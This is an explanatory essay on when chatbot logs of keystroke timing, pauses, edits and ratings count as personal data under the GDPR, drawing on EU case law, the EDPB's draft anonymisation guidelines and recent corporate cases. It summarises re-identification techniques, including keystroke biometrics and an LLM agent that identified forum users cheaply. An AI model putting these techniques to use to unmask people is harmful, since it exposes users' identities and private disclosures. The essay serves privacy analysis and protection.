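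A company or browser can also make the timestamps less precise. According to Morales and colleagues, Tor Browser was the only browser in 2020 that tried to hide typing behaviour this way. Some research datasets have imprecise timestamps by accident. *Robust Keystroke Biometric Anomaly Detection* (2016) describes one dataset in which the clock advanced in steps of about 46.4 milliseconds and another in which the steps were 15.6 milliseconds.

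Suppose the clock rounds the timings of Nora's four key presses down to its last step. With steps of 15.6 milliseconds, the distance from her template is 9, which happens to be slightly less than the original 12. With steps of 46.4 milliseconds, it rises to 29, still below the threshold of 50. With steps of 100 milliseconds, her flight times become 200, 300 and 100, and the distance jumps to 103, nearly as large as the stranger's. All four hold times become 100, so they no longer distinguish one key from another.

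This arithmetic covers only four keystrokes, so it can't predict the error rate of a modern system. Rounding timestamps or adding small random delays to them protects a short session better than a long history, because the errors tend to cancel out over many keystrokes.

### Linking accounts through what people write

The company also has Nora's words, and language models have made it much easier to identify people from text. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent summaries of people's posts on Hacker News, a technology forum, and let it search the web. It correctly identified 226 of 338 users, and 90% of its identifications were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. These users had linked their forum profiles to LinkedIn, and the researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers for the test. People who try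 to stay anonymous would probably be harder to identify.

A second test used text closer to a chatbot log. Anthropic had published partly redacted transcripts of interviews that an AI conducted with 125 scientists. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on the transcripts of 33 who had talked about their past research, and judged that it correctly identified nine. It also named two people who didn't fit the transcripts. The researchers had no record of the scientists' identities, so they checked the matches by hand.

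They also built a system that compares accounts with a fixed list of candidates. A language model extracts clues such as interests, writing style and details that people reveal by accident. A search then finds similar profiles, and a stronger model examines the best matches. When set so that 99% of its matches were right, the system linked 45.1% of Hacker News accounts to the correct LinkedIn profile, compared with 0.1% for an older method. It found only 2.8% of matches on a harder task, which was to link the same person's accounts across Reddit's film communities.

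None of these tests used typing data, but it could be combined with text comparison. If typing narrows a million users to 10,000, and text comparison wrongly matches one in a thousand of those, about ten people other than the right one remain. This assumes the two methods make unrelated mistakes. People who share a first language or job may type alike and also write alike, and then more than ten would remain.

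Nora's 40-word question contains little that a language model could use to identify her. A year of her conversations could mention her job, town and family, and the company might identify her from those details without measuring her keystrokes.

### Which signals can single someone out

Detailed keystroke timing is the only behavioural signal on the list with good evidence that it can distinguish people by itself. Timing data from a few prompts is often enough to pick the right person from a small group. Based on published results, it can't reliably pick one person from a million, but it can narrow down the candidates considerably.

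An edit trace can identify someone through the text it records. The sentence Nora deleted, which mentioned her father's illness and his age at diagnosis, is a better clue to her identity than anything in the prompt she sent. Without the text, the number of deletions and the total typing time might help distinguish between a few candidates, but many people will have similar totals.

A thumbs-up reveals almost nothing about who gave it. Singling out one person among a million takes about 20 yes-or-no facts that each halve the number of candidates, and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down provides at most one. The same is true of a single copy, scroll or regenerate click. Nora's seven-second pause is only slightly more useful. If one user in 50 pauses for about that long, 20,000 candidates remain, and she may not pause for seven seconds next time.

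Both records reveal far more when someone can connect them to other data. The exact time of a thumbs-up can link it to a network log that shows who was using the service at that moment, and a session code can link Nora's pause to her account.

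## When the data relates to a person

Under the GDPR, information is personal data if it relates to a natural person and that person is identified or identifiable. How well a system recognises people by their typing matters for the second condition. Some records, such as a server's temperature, fail the first because they aren't about a person, however much the company knows about its users.

Most records in Nora's log easily meet this part of the definition. For example, a record that account u-4821 regenerated an answer at 2:03 describes something she did. The harder cases are records that a company collects to learn about its servers or its model, and records that mention someone else.

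### An exam script as personal data

The leading case is about an accountancy exam. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed the same paper four times. In May 2010 he asked the Institute of Chartered Accountants of Ireland for all the personal data it held about him. The institute sent 17 documents but withheld his exam script, which it said contained no personal data. The Irish Data Protection Commissioner agreed with the institute. The dispute reached the Irish Supreme Court, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, to interpret the definition of personal data.

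In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the CJEU read "any information" broadly to include opinions and assessments as well as facts, provided that they relate to the person. Information relates to a person if it is linked to that particular person "by reason of its content, purpose or effect".

Nowak's answers had all three links to him. Their content showed what he knew and how he reasoned, and a script written by hand also shows the candidate's handwriting. The institute's purpose in collecting the answers was to judge his abilities. The result could affect his chances of entering the profession or getting a job.

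Because the test uses the word "or", one link should be enough. But the information in Nowak had all three, so the case is a limited guide to information with only a single, weak link, such as many of the records in a chatbot log.

The examiner's comments were Nowak's personal data too, since they recorded an assessment of him. The court added that they also related to the examiner. Information can relate to several people, and it is the personal data of each one who is identifiable. The exam questions were not Nowak's personal data.

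The Commissioner and the Irish government had pointed out that this classification would give candidates rights to see and correct their scripts. The court said these consequences couldn't affect the classification. Candidates also couldn't use the right of correction to change their wrong answers, because the errors accurately show what they knew at the time.

The case arose under the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which the GDPR replaced in 2018. The core wording of the definition stayed the same.

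### The narrower view in YS

Three years before Nowak, the CJEU had read the definition more narrowly. In *YS v Minister voor Immigratie, Integratie en Asiel* (2014), three applicants for Dutch residence permits wanted to see the "minute" in their files, an internal document in which a case officer explains the reasons for a decision. A minute contained facts about the applicant, such as name, nationality and religion, and a legal analysis that applied the rules to those facts.

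The court held that the facts were personal data, including any that reappeared in the legal analysis, but that the analysis itself was not. At most, the analysis was information about how the authority had assessed the applicant's situation and applied the law to it. An applicant can check a date of birth and have it corrected, but can't do the same with a legal argument. The court also thought that access to the analysis would serve the right to see administrative documents, which data protection law doesn't cover.

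The two judgments are hard to reconcile. A legal analysis helps to decide whether someone may stay in a country, so it affects that person at least as much as an examiner's comment affects a trainee accountant. In YS the court also reasoned from the consequences of the classification, which it declined to do in Nowak. Yet in Nowak the court didn't overrule YS, and cited it as a contrasting case. Nowak is probably the better guide, because it is later and sets out a general test. A company whose records analyse something other than the user can still rely on YS.

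### The 2026 draft guidelines

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, restated the test in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). It adopted them on 7 July 2026 as a draft to update a 2014 opinion, and took public comments until 30 October. EDPB guidelines don't bind the courts, but they indicate how regulators intend to apply the GDPR.

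Paragraph 16 defines the three links. Information relates to a person through its content if it describes their characteristics or actions. It relates to them through its purpose if someone uses it, or is likely to use it, to evaluate, treat or influence them in a particular way. It relates to them through its effect if processing it is liable to affect their rights and interests, even when the information is mainly about an object, an organisation or someone else. There must be "a concrete possibility" that someone could treat the person differently as a result.

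| Link | Example in the draft | Counterpart in a chatbot log |
|---|---|---|
| Content | A patient's medical record | "Deleted a sentence at 0:47" |
| Purpose | The value of a house, used to set the owner's taxes | Pauses, used to decide how simply the chatbot should explain things to this user |
| Effect | The location of taxis, collected to plan routes | Gaps between prompts on a work account, collected to plan server capacity |

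In the taxi example, a company tracks its cars to choose better routes. The data is mainly about the cars, but it also lets the company monitor the drivers' performance and see when they take a break, so it relates to the drivers as well. By the same reasoning, a chatbot company can't take timing data outside the GDPR just by promising to use it only for engineering, because what the data would allow the company to do to the user also matters.

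Paragraph 17 adds that information can relate to a person even if someone must process it further to reveal the link. The EDPB considers this especially relevant to aggregate data, which at first seems to describe only groups.

### Hard cases from Nora's session

Suppose an engineer suspects that the chatbot's text box sometimes freezes, and logs every gap in typing longer than five seconds. The log includes Nora's seven-second pause before she typed "Parkinson's", along with her session code, s-77. The text box was working and Nora had simply paused, so the record describes her behaviour. It therefore relates to her through its content, whatever the engineer's purpose.

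The engineer could instead measure, for example, how long the server takes to start answering a prompt. A figure of 1.2 seconds describes the server, and has no evident link to Nora if the company stores it without a session code or an exact time. If the company stores it with both, the record also shows that she was using the chatbot at that moment, which is information about her.

The effect of the pause on Nora is less clear. A taxi driver has an employer who can act on a long break. Nora is asking a private question on her own account, so the pause could affect her only if the company had some way of treating her differently because of it, for example by giving hesitant users more cautious answers. If she were at work and her manager could see the log, her position would be much closer to the driver's.

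Nora's deleted sentence, "My father was diagnosed with Parkinson's at 52", is about her father. It is also about Nora, because it gives her family history in a question about her own shaking hands. Under Nowak it relates to both of them, and it is personal data for each who is identifiable.

This could create a conflict over access. If the father were identifiable and asked the company for his data, he would learn from the sentence that someone had been asking a chatbot about his illness, and he could probably guess who. The GDPR limits the right to a copy where providing one would adversely affect other people's rights, so the company would have to consider Nora's interests before answering him. The record that she spent three seconds deleting the sentence is simpler because it describes only her behaviour.

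When Nora deletes the paragraph on Parkinson's from the chatbot's second answer, she may be expressing an opinion that the paragraph is wrong or unhelpful. In EDPS v SRB (2025), the CJEU held that opinions relate to the people who express them. If she deletes it out of fear, the edit isn't really an opinion of the answer, but it is still something she did.

In the text she edited, a passage about her symptoms relates to her, but a general explanation of low blood sugar is more like the exam questions in Nowak, which weren't the candidate's data. If the company interprets her edit and adds "prefers not to read about Parkinson's" to her profile, that note is an assessment of her. It could also be wrong in a way that an incorrect exam answer is not, and she could then ask the company to correct it.

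**An average over a million users.** Suppose that 999,999 users pause for exactly 4 seconds on average and Nora pauses for 7. Including her raises the average to 4.000003 seconds. Anyone who has both averages, and knows how many people each covers, can recover her pause:

1,000,000 × 4.000003 − 999,999 × 4 = 7

The precise averages therefore contain information about Nora, although neither mentions her. If the company rounds them to one decimal place, both become 4.0 and the calculation no longer works. A single rounded average over a million people has no realistic link to any of them. But if the company compares Nora with the average and labels her "hesitant", the label relates to her.

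### Is the data about the user or the model?

Laboratories that train models on clicks and edits want to know which answers are good, so they could reasonably argue that the resulting data is about the answers rather than the users. A label such as "second answer better than first" doesn't mention the user who clicked, and the same click from anyone else would be just as useful to the laboratory.

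Both judgments partly support this argument. In Nowak the court contrasted an exam, which aims to establish one person's performance, with a representative survey, which aims to collect information that doesn't depend on the individual. In YS the legal analysis used the applicant's personal data without becoming personal data itself. A laboratory could similarly describe a preference label as an analysis of two answers that happens to use Nora's click.

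However, the laboratory's aim matters only for the purpose link. A log entry showing that Nora regenerated an answer at 2:03 still describes what she did. The examiner's comments in Nowak are also a closer comparison than the survey. The comments assessed the candidate, but the court held that they also related to the examiner who wrote them. Nora's judgement of an answer can likewise be about the answer and also relate to her. The court mentioned surveys while explaining what exams are for, and didn't decide whether one person's survey responses are personal data. In YS, too, the facts about the applicants were still protected when they appeared in the legal analysis.

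The argument therefore fails for the event log but becomes stronger as the company removes the details of who did what. A label comparing two generic answers, with no session code and none of Nora's words, probably doesn't relate to her. But a laboratory can't train a reward model on labels alone. It also needs the text, as Meta did when it trained on heart reactions. In Nora's case that text would describe her symptoms, so the training example would relate to her even if the label alone did not.

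The argument is weakest when a company tailors answers to individual users, as with the persona-based reward model that Jin and colleagues built. The company then uses the data to treat each person in a particular way, which also links the data to that person by purpose.

### Keyboard monitoring at work

Several decisions about keyboard records arose from disputes over staff monitoring. The records came from known employees' work computers, so there was little reason to argue about whether they related to a person.

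The case closest to a log of pauses comes from France, where the data protection authority, the CNIL, fined a real estate company €40,000 on 19 December 2024 for excessive surveillance of its staff. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Property watch real estate company fined for excessive surveillance* (2025), software on employees' computers recorded inactivity whenever someone didn't use the keyboard or mouse for a set time, between 3 and 15 minutes. The company could reduce employees' pay for this inactivity. It had also installed two cameras that continuously recorded pictures and sound in staff work and break areas.

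The company used the software from September 2021 to October 2022 to track remote employees' working time and evaluate their productivity, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Employee monitoring at work*. The software was Time Doctor, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *France*. It also took regular screenshots, but the inactivity records did not require the words that employees typed. These records related to the employees through all three links, because they described each person's behaviour, served to evaluate it and could lower that person's pay.

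The CNIL seems to have assumed that records of not typing were personal data. The GDPR Enforcement Tracker, a database of fines, lists the articles cited in the case, which cover data minimisation, the legal basis for processing, information for the people concerned, security and impact assessments. Article 4, which defines personal data, isn't among them. The case is good evidence that a regulator will treat such records as personal data, but weaker evidence that it would do the same for a seven-second pause that nobody uses to judge the user.

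The German Federal Labour Court dealt with a much more detailed log in July 2017. *Evidence from long-term keylogger surveillance cannot be used in a dismissal lawsuit* (Schreiner, 2018) describes a web developer whose employer banned private use of its computers. In April 2015 the employer emailed staff that it would log all internet traffic and invited objections, but nobody objected. It then installed a keylogger on the developer's computer, a program that recorded every keystroke and regularly took screenshots. The records showed that he had programmed and played a science-fiction game and handled email for his father's firm. He said he had done so only briefly and during breaks, but the employer dismissed him.

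The developer won in every court. The Federal Labour Court held that the employer had no valid consent, because it had never told staff that it would record every keystroke and because silence isn't agreement. It also held that the surveillance wasn't necessary for the employment relationship. The court considered it a severe intrusion, comparable to constant video surveillance, and said only hard evidence of a serious breach of duty could have justified it. The employer couldn't use the records as evidence, so the dismissal failed. Baden-Württemberg's data protection commissioner (LfDI) said in a press release the same day, *Bundesarbeitsgericht* (2017), that the ruling considerably strengthened employees' right to control information about themselves.

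German law at the time prohibited an employer from collecting personal data without a justification. By Schreiner's account, the court went straight to the possible justifications, so it too assumed that a keystroke log was personal data. The court also said that an employer could monitor browser history alone without prior suspicion. That distinction concerns how far an employer may go, so it doesn't mean that browser history isn't personal data.

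The UK Information Commissioner's Office published guidance on monitoring workers in October 2023. The guidance gives keystroke monitoring as an example and explains employers' duties under data protection law. It is not a ruling on a dispute, and it is based on the assumption that records of what workers type relate to those workers.

### DeepSeek's keystroke patterns

DeepSeek gave regulators a more direct chance to consider chatbot users. In early 2025 its privacy policy listed "keystroke patterns or rhythms" among the technical data it collected automatically, along with details such as device model and IP address. The policy presented all this as information about users, so it gave little support to the argument that typing rhythm is only about a device.

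Regulators acted quickly, but on other grounds. On 30 January 2025 the Italian authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The companies behind the chatbot had told the authority that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. In April, South Korea's privacy regulator announced that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including what they typed into the chatbot, to companies in China and the United States without the users' consent. In June, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google for unlawfully transferring data to China.

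These actions show that regulators will pursue a chatbot company over users' data, but they didn't depend on whether typing rhythm relates to a person. DeepSeek's policy is therefore better evidence of what one company said it collected than of how the law classifies that data.

### Meta's recording of its staff

In April 2026, *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Meta was installing software on its US employees' work computers. Citing Reuters, it said the software would capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots for training AI. According to heise online's *Meta records employee mouse movements and keystrokes for AI training*, Meta aimed to develop agents that can carry out office tasks by themselves. A Meta spokesperson said the recording was solely for AI training and not for surveillance or performance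 reviews.

If that is accurate, the recordings relate only weakly to individual employees through their purpose, since Meta wants to know how people use computers in general. They would still relate to employees through their content, because they show what each person typed and clicked.

Whether such data also affects employees is now in dispute. In July, The Irish Times' *Meta employees who sought leave were tagged by AI for mass lay-offs* (2026) reported on a California lawsuit alleging that Meta used AI tools and data from monitoring keystrokes and activity to choose whom to lay off. The data may not have come from the AI training software. But if a company did use keystroke records in this way, the records would be clearly linked to the employees by their effect under the European test, whatever the company's original reason for collecting them.

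The European response has been limited so far. According to Allwork.Space's *Meta's AI click tracking tool collects more employee data than initially disclosed* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, Meta told the Irish Data Protection Commission, its lead privacy regulator in the EU, that the tool's "primary purpose" did not include collecting data about EU staff or capturing what appears on screens. A critic quoted in the article objected that staff had written their chat messages for work, and that feeding them into an AI model was incompatible with that purpose. This objection, like the workplace rulings, assumes that the messages are personal data and concerns what the employer may do with them.

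*Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported later in June that Meta had itself decided to pause the programme over security concerns, for an unknown length of time. On 4 December, Ireland's Data Protection Commission said in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) that it had been in contact with several global technology companies about AI agents and related model training, a much wider subject than the recording of staff.

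Meta's statement about the tool's "primary purpose" leaves open whether the software incidentally captures European employees' data. For example, a US employee's screen could show a message from a colleague in Dublin. If the software recorded it, the message would relate to the colleague through its content, even though Meta only wanted to learn how the US employee used the computer.

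## When the person is identifiable, and to whom

Information that relates to someone is personal data only if that person is identified or identifiable. Nora's log clearly meets this condition while the chatbot company stores it with her account. It is less clear whether a copy held by a contractor, a university or a buyer does, because each of them knows different things about her.

Under Recital 26, in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, a person is identifiable if there are means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, "either by the controller or by another person". Lawyers have long disagreed about the words "another person". On an absolute reading, data is personal for everyone if anyone could identify the person, while a relative reading makes it depend on whether the particular holder could realistically do so. The CJEU has moved towards the relative reading over the past decade,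 but it has also made it hard for a company to escape the GDPR by leaving the identification to someone else.

### From IP addresses to a press release

Patrick Breyer, a German politician, objected when German federal institutions kept the IP addresses of people who visited their websites. The addresses were dynamic, meaning they changed with each new connection. The institutions knew the address and the time of the visit, but only the visitor's internet provider knew which customer had used the address.

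In Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland (2016), the CJEU held that one party doesn't need to have all the information needed to identify someone. It excluded means of identification that are illegal or would take disproportionate time, cost and labour, because the risk of identification is then insignificant in practice. German law didn't let the internet provider give a customer's name directly to a website operator. After a cyberattack, however, the operator could apparently go to the authorities, who could get the name from the provider. If the German court confirmed that this route existed, dynamic IP addresses were personal data for the operator. This was a generous reading of "reasonably likely", since the operator would have no occasion to use the route against most visitors, who never attack the website.

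Seven years later, in Gesamtverband Autoteile-Handel v Scania (2023), the court considered whether vehicle identification numbers are personal data. A German association of parts dealers wanted the truck maker Scania to make these numbers available. A vehicle's registration certificate shows its number beside the holder's name and address. The court held that the number is not personal data in itself but becomes so for anyone who reasonably has the means to connect it with a person. If the parts dealers had those means, the number was personal data for them and, indirectly, for Scania when it passed the number on, even if Scania couldn't make the connection itself.

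The IAB Europe judgment of March 2024 concerned data closer to a chatbot's preference data. IAB Europe, an association of online advertising companies, had designed a standard string of characters that records which uses of their data a web user has agreed to, without the user's name. The court held that the string is personal data if someone can reasonably associate it with an identifier such as the IP address of the user's device. IAB Europe couldn't do this without outside help, but the court found it sufficient that its members had to provide the necessary information on request. A file of Nora's preferred answers with a session code attached is in much the same position if the company can trace the code to her IP address.

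On the same day, the court decided OC v Commission, which concerned a press release from the EU's anti-fraud office accusing a Greek scientist of misusing a research grant. The release didn't name her, but it gave details such as the size of the grant and her father's job at the university involved. The General Court, a lower court, had found that readers couldn't identify her by reasonable means. The CJEU disagreed. As the EDPB explains in its draft guidelines, a press release is meant for journalists, some of whom are investigators with better research skills than the average reader, so the court had to consider what they could find out. A laboratory that publishes chat logs for anyone to download would also have to consider what skilled readers could find out.

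### EDPS v SRB

In September 2025, the CJEU dealt with a situation that none of these cases involved, in which a company replaces names with codes and sends the result to someone without the key. Data is commonly shared for research this way.

In June 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, took charge when Banco Popular Español failed. It later had to decide whether the bank's former shareholders and creditors deserved compensation, and it invited their comments on a preliminary decision. It then sent some of the comments to Deloitte, the firm it had hired to value the procedure's effects on the shareholders and creditors. Deloitte received codes instead of names, and only the SRB could link the codes to the names.

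Several people complained that the SRB had never told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, found that Deloitte had received personal data and that the SRB had broken its duty to inform people. The General Court annulled that decision in 2023, and the EDPS appealed. The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

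According to the CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the court held that opinions relate to their authors. It also rejected the absolute reading of identifiability, holding that pseudonymised data is not personal data "in all cases and for every person", because pseudonymisation may effectively prevent anyone but the controller from identifying the people concerned.

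The SRB still lost the argument about its duty to inform. That duty is part of the controller's relationship with the people whose data it collects, so the court considered whether the SRB could identify them at the time of collection. It could, so it had to tell the authors about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone. By the same reasoning, a chatbot company that plans to give coded logs to a university must tell its users, even if the university could never find out who they are.

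The court didn't decide whether Deloitte could in fact identify the authors, and sent the case back to the General Court. Its ruling on whose perspective matters covered only one duty, so the answer remains uncertain for others, such as the rules on sending data outside the EU. The official notice of the judgment, *Case C-413/23 P* (2025), lists the EDPB as intervening in support of the EDPS, and the European Commission in support of the SRB. The EDPB and the Commission disagreed again soon afterwards, when the Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data.

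### Identifying someone without a name

The EDPB's draft turns these judgments into a general test. Identifying a person means distinguishing them from others in a given context, which makes it possible to treat them differently. This can be done with a name or a combination of ordinary attributes. The EDPB's example is a street where many people wear black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one person in a black suit has a dog. The draft's list of possible attributes includes behavioural ones.

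A chatbot log can single someone out in the same way. Suppose 1,000 people use the service in an hour, and 100 of them regenerate an answer, 50 edit one and 20 pause for about seven seconds. If these behaviours are unrelated, the chance that anyone besides Nora did all three is about one in ten, so her row in the log is probably unique. The row identifies her only if someone can connect it to a person whom they could treat differently.

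A website can make that connection without knowing who its visitors are. Browser type, operating system, screen resolution and time zone together often form a fingerprint that few devices share. In another of the EDPB's examples, several websites send an advertising company codes based on such fingerprints, along with the pages people visited, but no names, email addresses or IP addresses. The advertising company uses the codes to recognise the same people on different sites and choose their adverts. The EDPB considers those people identifiable to the company, since it is already treating them differently.

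For data to be anonymous, the risk of identification must be insignificant, though not necessarily zero. To judge this, the EDPB considers how detailed the data is, who has access to it, what other information a holder could obtain, what that would cost and what technology is available or foreseeable. The holder's means of identifying people include means available through others. For example, a business partner that lacks the skill to re-identify users could hire a specialist, so the specialist's methods count as the partner's own.

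Some obstacles to identification count for more than others:

| What stops a holder from identifying Nora | Weight in the EDPB's draft |
|---|---|
| It is impossible, or would take disproportionate time, cost and labour | Enough by itself, for as long as it remains true |
| The law prohibits it | Usually enough, unless there is evidence of a concrete risk that someone will break the law |
| A contract prohibits it | Can support technical measures but shouldn't replace them |
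| The holder has no wish to do it | Very little |

The EDPB distrusts contracts because the parties can revise or ignore them. It also distrusts motive, since motives are hard to prove and can change, and people sometimes identify others by accident. Its position on motive is not entirely consistent, though. It also says that the value of the re-identified data matters where it offsets the cost of obtaining it, and a holder with a lot to gain has a motive in the ordinary sense. The EDPB presumably treats the two differently because an outsider can estimate what data is worth but can't check a company's assurance that it isn't interested.

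Legal prohibitions can fail too. In one example, a media company wants to share data with a public authority. The data is anonymous for the authority, which can be expected to obey the law. But the company's network security is getting old, and foreign hackers could intercept the data and steal the records needed to decode it. The data isn't anonymous for the hackers, so the company decides to upgrade its security before testing again.

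Anonymous data may become personal as re-identification methods improve and more information becomes available. The EDPB therefore recommends checking periodically whether data is still anonymous. This is a practical concern for chat logs because language models have become much better at identifying people from their writing.

### Five holders of the same log

The next table applies the draft test to Nora's log in five different hands.

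| Holder | What the holder has | Is Nora identifiable to this holder? |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot company, while she is logged in | The log and her account | Yes, the company has already identified her |
| The chatbot company, after she logs out | A session code, her IP address, browser details and perhaps her typing | Almost certainly during the session; afterwards it depends on what the company keeps |
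| A vendor that analyses logs for the company | A coded copy | Yes, because the company can identify her |
| An independent researcher | A coded copy without the key | It depends mainly on whether the copy includes her text |
| A buyer of the whole business | The log and her account | Yes |

The user remains identifiable to the company even if it moves her typing events to a file that contains only the session code s-77, because the company also holds the table that links s-77 to her account, u-4821. The question of which means are reasonably likely to be used to identify someone arises only when the holder of the data hasn't yet identified that person.

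Suppose Nora logs out and opens a private window, and the server assigns it the code s-78. While the window is open, the company can use the code to distinguish her from other visitors and, for example, make her prove that she isn't a bot. That should make her identifiable to the company under the EDPB's definition, even though the company doesn't know her name.

Once she closes the window, the code no longer identifies anyone by itself. If the company has kept her IP address, its position is much like that of the German institutions in Breyer, at least in countries with a similar legal route to the internet provider's records. The company may not need that route, because the same address probably appears in her account log.

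If the company deletes the address and browser details and keeps only her keystroke times, it would have to recognise her typing to identify her. The EDPB doesn't set a percentage at which the risk of identification stops being insignificant, but it looks for results precise and reliable enough to distinguish someone. A 2020 system picked the right typist from 100,000 candidates 1.8% of the time, which hardly meets that standard. A match that is right 89% of the time among five candidates, as in the earlier invented example, probably does. The same keystroke file could therefore be personal data or not depending on which other technical details the company keeps, and a promise never to run the comparison would make little difference.

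Even if the records of her private session are personal data, Nora may have trouble getting a copy. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a controller that can show it is unable to identify someone doesn't have to answer an access request, unless the person supplies information that lets it find their data. Nora would probably need to save something from the session, such as the code in her cookie, before closing the window.

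A vendor that only follows the chatbot company's instructions is a processor, and the EDPB judges whether the vendor's data are personal from the company's perspective. In its example, a shop sends customer records to an agency for analysis. Because the shop can identify the customers, the records are personal data for the agency too. Without this rule, a company could avoid the GDPR by sending coded data to a contractor. The EDPB derives the rule from the purpose of the GDPR's provisions on processors and doesn't cite a judgment that decides the point.

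The position changes if the vendor also uses the logs for itself, for example to improve a bot detector that it sells to other websites. The vendor then decides the purpose of that use, and the test is whether the vendor itself can identify people. That test may not help it much, because if it can recognise Nora's browser or typing on several customers' sites, it resembles the advertising company with the fingerprints.

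The EDPB's example of an independent researcher is an institute that receives patient records from a hospital. The records don't identify anyone by themselves, the institute chooses its own purposes and methods, and the data never goes back to the hospital. The EDPB would judge whether the data is personal from the institute's perspective.

Suppose the chatbot company replaces u-4821 with R-19, keeps the key and gives a university the coded log. If the log contains only clicks and durations, such as "R-19 regenerated after 35 seconds", the university has no realistic way to identify Nora, so the data is probably anonymous to the university. If the log includes raw keystroke times, the university would need another sample of her typing under her name to identify her. Most researchers wouldn't have one, but a team that had already run a typing study on its own students might.

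The text of Nora's prompts is the greater risk. The AI agent that Lermen and colleagues used to identify forum users cost between $1 and $4 per attempt. At that rate, running a similar agent on 1,000 chatbot users would cost $1,000 to $4,000, and a research group could hardly call that disproportionate. The agent would probably fail to identify Nora from her single question about shaking hands, but it might well succeed with a year of her conversations.

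A contract that forbids the researchers from trying to identify users would help only a little. Letting them analyse the log on the company's own computers, without any way to copy it, would help more. The data remains personal for the chatbot company in either case, because the company has the key.

Whether the data is personal for the researchers also depends on who might receive it next. Following the CJEU, the EDPB says that if a holder is reasonably likely to pass data to a third party, and "it cannot be ruled out" that this recipient could identify people by reasonably likely means, the data is personal for both the transfer and the recipient. It also becomes indirectly personal for the original holder. "Cannot be ruled out" is a low threshold, and a university that expected to share the log with a company that also held the users' email addresses and old messages would probably meet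 it.

### The sale of Character.AI's chats

A court in Delaware is considering a sale of chat logs. The court is applying American bankruptcy and privacy law rather than the European test, but the facts show what a buyer can receive.

Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies soon asked for an independent ombudsman to advise the court on users' privacy. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* that the office called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous" about selling chats. The office also noted that when users asked whether their conversations were private, the chatbot answered that it wouldn't share anything without their permission.

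In November the company chose a newly formed firm, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, as its opening bidder at $10 million. The judge allowed this on condition that the company name the firm's backer, which was the investment firm Octave Advisors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia filed an objection to a planned auction of Character.AI users' chat histories. The sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), each chat was linked to the user's profile, IP address and other metadata, and to risk scores for users the company had flagged. The attorneys general did not list typing records among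 the data for sale. They objected that the buyer wouldn't have to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or honour deletion requests, and could resell the data.

The court then ordered the appointment of an ombudsman, who must report before any sale goes through, according to a statement from North Carolina's attorney general relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

On 2 December the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The price also covers the brand, apps and AI models, so it doesn't show what the chats alone were worth. The company denied that it was selling user data to a data buyer. It said that user information was moving with the platform so that people could keep their accounts, characters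 and chat histories, and that the accounts and data of under-18s were excluded. The court still has to approve the sale and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

This would be an easy case under the European test. The new owner has to recognise each returning user to show them their old chats, so the users must be identifiable to it. The company's explanation may be a good answer to the charge that it is selling data for its own sake, but it also confirms that the records can still be linked to particular people.

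The sale also shows why the EDPB gives contractual promises so little weight. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that, under the November contract, the sale depended on a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without further consent from users, and the company's privacy promises would end at closing. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, called bankruptcy a way to escape privacy obligations "free of charge", as quoted in EPIC's *AI Weekly*. The attorneys general argue that privacy laws still apply in bankruptcy. The company said in its December statement that the buyer was committed to maintaining high privacy standards.

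Suppose Nora's chatbot company went bankrupt and sold its typing logs, labelled only with session codes, to one buyer and its user accounts to another. The first buyer couldn't immediately identify Nora, but it could later buy the accounts, merge with the company that held them, or pay for a comparison of the two files. If any of these were reasonably likely, the typing logs would be personal data for the first buyer from the start. Deleting the session codes before the sale would protect Nora better than a contract clause forbidding such deals.

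### Too easy to evade, or too hard to apply

Supporters of the absolute reading worry that companies could use the relative one to evade the GDPR. A group of companies could keep the key in one subsidiary and the logs in another, which could then say that it held no personal data. A holder for whom data is anonymous has no duties under the GDPR for that data. It doesn't have to secure the data, report a leak or answer questions from the people concerned, who may never learn that it has their records.

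The EDPB's rules on processors and onward transfers close much of this gap. The second subsidiary must treat the logs as personal data if it works on the first one's instructions, or if it works independently but can realistically obtain the key from the first. The remaining weakness is enforcement, because a regulator would have to find out how the group really shares its data.

Other critics object that companies can't apply the test reliably. The same file can be personal data for one holder and anonymous for the next, and its status can change when a recipient hires a specialist or a better model comes out. The EDPB says that, depending on the circumstances, those able to identify someone might include rogue employees, the person's partners, friends and neighbours, investigative journalists, foreign intelligence agencies and criminals. A small research team can't assess all of them. The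 EDPB offers a "simplified approach" that ignores differences between holders, and accepts that a company using it may treat data as personal when the law doesn't require this. This approach is sensible for a cautious company, but it also suggests that the full test is difficult to apply.

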